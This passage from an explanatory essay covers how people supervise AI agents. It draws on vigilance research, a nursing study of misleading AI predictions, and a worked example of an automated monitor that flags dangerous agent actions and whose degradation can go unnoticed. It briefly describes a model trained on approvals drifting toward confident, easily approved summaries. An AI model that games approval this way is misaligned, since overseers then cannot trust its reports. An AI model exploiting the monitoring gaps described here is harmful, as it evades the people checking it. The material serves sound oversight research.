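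The paper also describes how weak supervision could make the agents worse. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a model. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed summary more readily than a complicated one that raises doubts. If developers reward whatever gets approved, the model will produce more of the confident summaries, and the next supervisor will see fewer reasons to question them.

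One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize as the work proceeds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

Their proposals fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments, such as asking "what evidence would change your mind?" before an approval.
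- Fewer and better decisions, for example by letting people review a complete batch of related changes together.
- Measures of how well people are supervising, including planted errors.
- Regular practice at doing the work without AI, and training in how to spot one's own fading attention.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Jobs that reward careful checking and go to people with the right expertise.

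The paper leaves testing these measures on AI agents to future research, but related experiments give some idea of what to expect. In Mackworth's clock experiment, breaks completely restored detection. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, professional baggage screeners did a simulated 60-minute task either without a pause or with ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes. Neither group got worse over the hour, so there was no decline for the breaks to prevent, but they made the work less distressing.

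Measuring supervision would be difficult too. An employer could track whether people spend less time on each review or disagree with the agent less often, but either change could mean they have stopped checking or that the agent has improved. Planting errors is a less ambiguous test, because the employer knows the reviewer should have objected. The paper acknowledges that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust to whatever their employer measures. For example, someone who knows reviews are timed can leave the review open while doing something else.

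### Testing people and AI together

Before adopting a tool, an organization can also test how its staff respond when the tool is wrong. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) proposes testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, does moderately well and fails, and reporting the results for each type of case separately.

In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Some saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, some saw notes highlighting relevant data, and some saw both or neither. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. A drop of more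 than 100 percent presumably means that participants were more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.

The participants had handled many of the same cases easily without AI. Adding the explanatory notes to the predictions made little difference, and showing the predictions as probabilities evidently did not lead people to discount the wrong ones.

An average would have hidden the harm from misleading predictions. Suppose accurate predictions improved performance by 60 percent and misleading ones reduced it by 108 percent. The tool would raise average performance as long as it misled nurses in fewer than about 36 percent of cases, so it could mislead them about one patient in five and still look like a clear success.

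Morey and colleagues acknowledge that their method is slow and expensive and requires expertise. It also can't cover every way a system might fail, and they warn that fixing the failures it reveals may create others. They want organizations to use the results to help staff recognize and recover from unexpected failures. The tests alone don't make anyone more attentive, but they can show which failures staff need to practice handling. The spacecraft experiment suggests that such practice works best when it matches the failure staff later face.

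### Letting a machine do the routine checking

If people are poor at watching for rare events, an employer can give that job to another machine. An automated monitor checks every action as thoroughly at the end of the day as at the beginning. In Anthropic's test, one such monitor blocked 89 percent of planted dangerous commands, while human testers refused 13.6 percent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends supplementing human review with automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgment.

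A monitor also changes the work left for people. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 50 of them dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 percent of the dangerous actions and 0.5 percent of the harmless ones.

| Actions | Number | Dangerous | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 45 | About 1 in 2 |
| Not flagged | 9,905 | 5 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 1 in 200 |

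A reviewer who sees only the flagged actions has 95 to read instead of 10,000, and nearly half of those 95 are dangerous. When dangerous actions are that common, the low-prevalence effect should largely disappear, and the reviewer also has time to look at each action properly. This large gain doesn't depend on anyone trying harder.

The actions that the monitor doesn't flag still pose the original problem. Dangerous ones are a tenth as common among them as before, so a person would have to check about 2,000 unflagged actions thoroughly to find one. Few people would keep that up. People would probably treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done with cancers that their software missed.

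Someone also has to notice if the monitor gets worse, much as Bainbridge's operators had to notice when an alarm stopped working. If the monitor broke down completely, the flags would stop and a reviewer would probably notice. But if an update halved its detection rate, the number of flags would fall only from 95 to about 72, because the false alarms would continue. A reviewer could easily attribute that drop to a quiet week or to the agent having become safer.

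Planted failures are more useful here than for testing people, since a monitor doesn't get tired of them and can process hundreds in an afternoon. If someone gave it 100 known dangerous actions after every update, a drop from about 90 detected to 45 would be obvious. But test writers can include only dangers they have thought of. To learn about the others, somebody still has to read a random sample of what the monitor let through, knowing that nearly all of it will be harmless.
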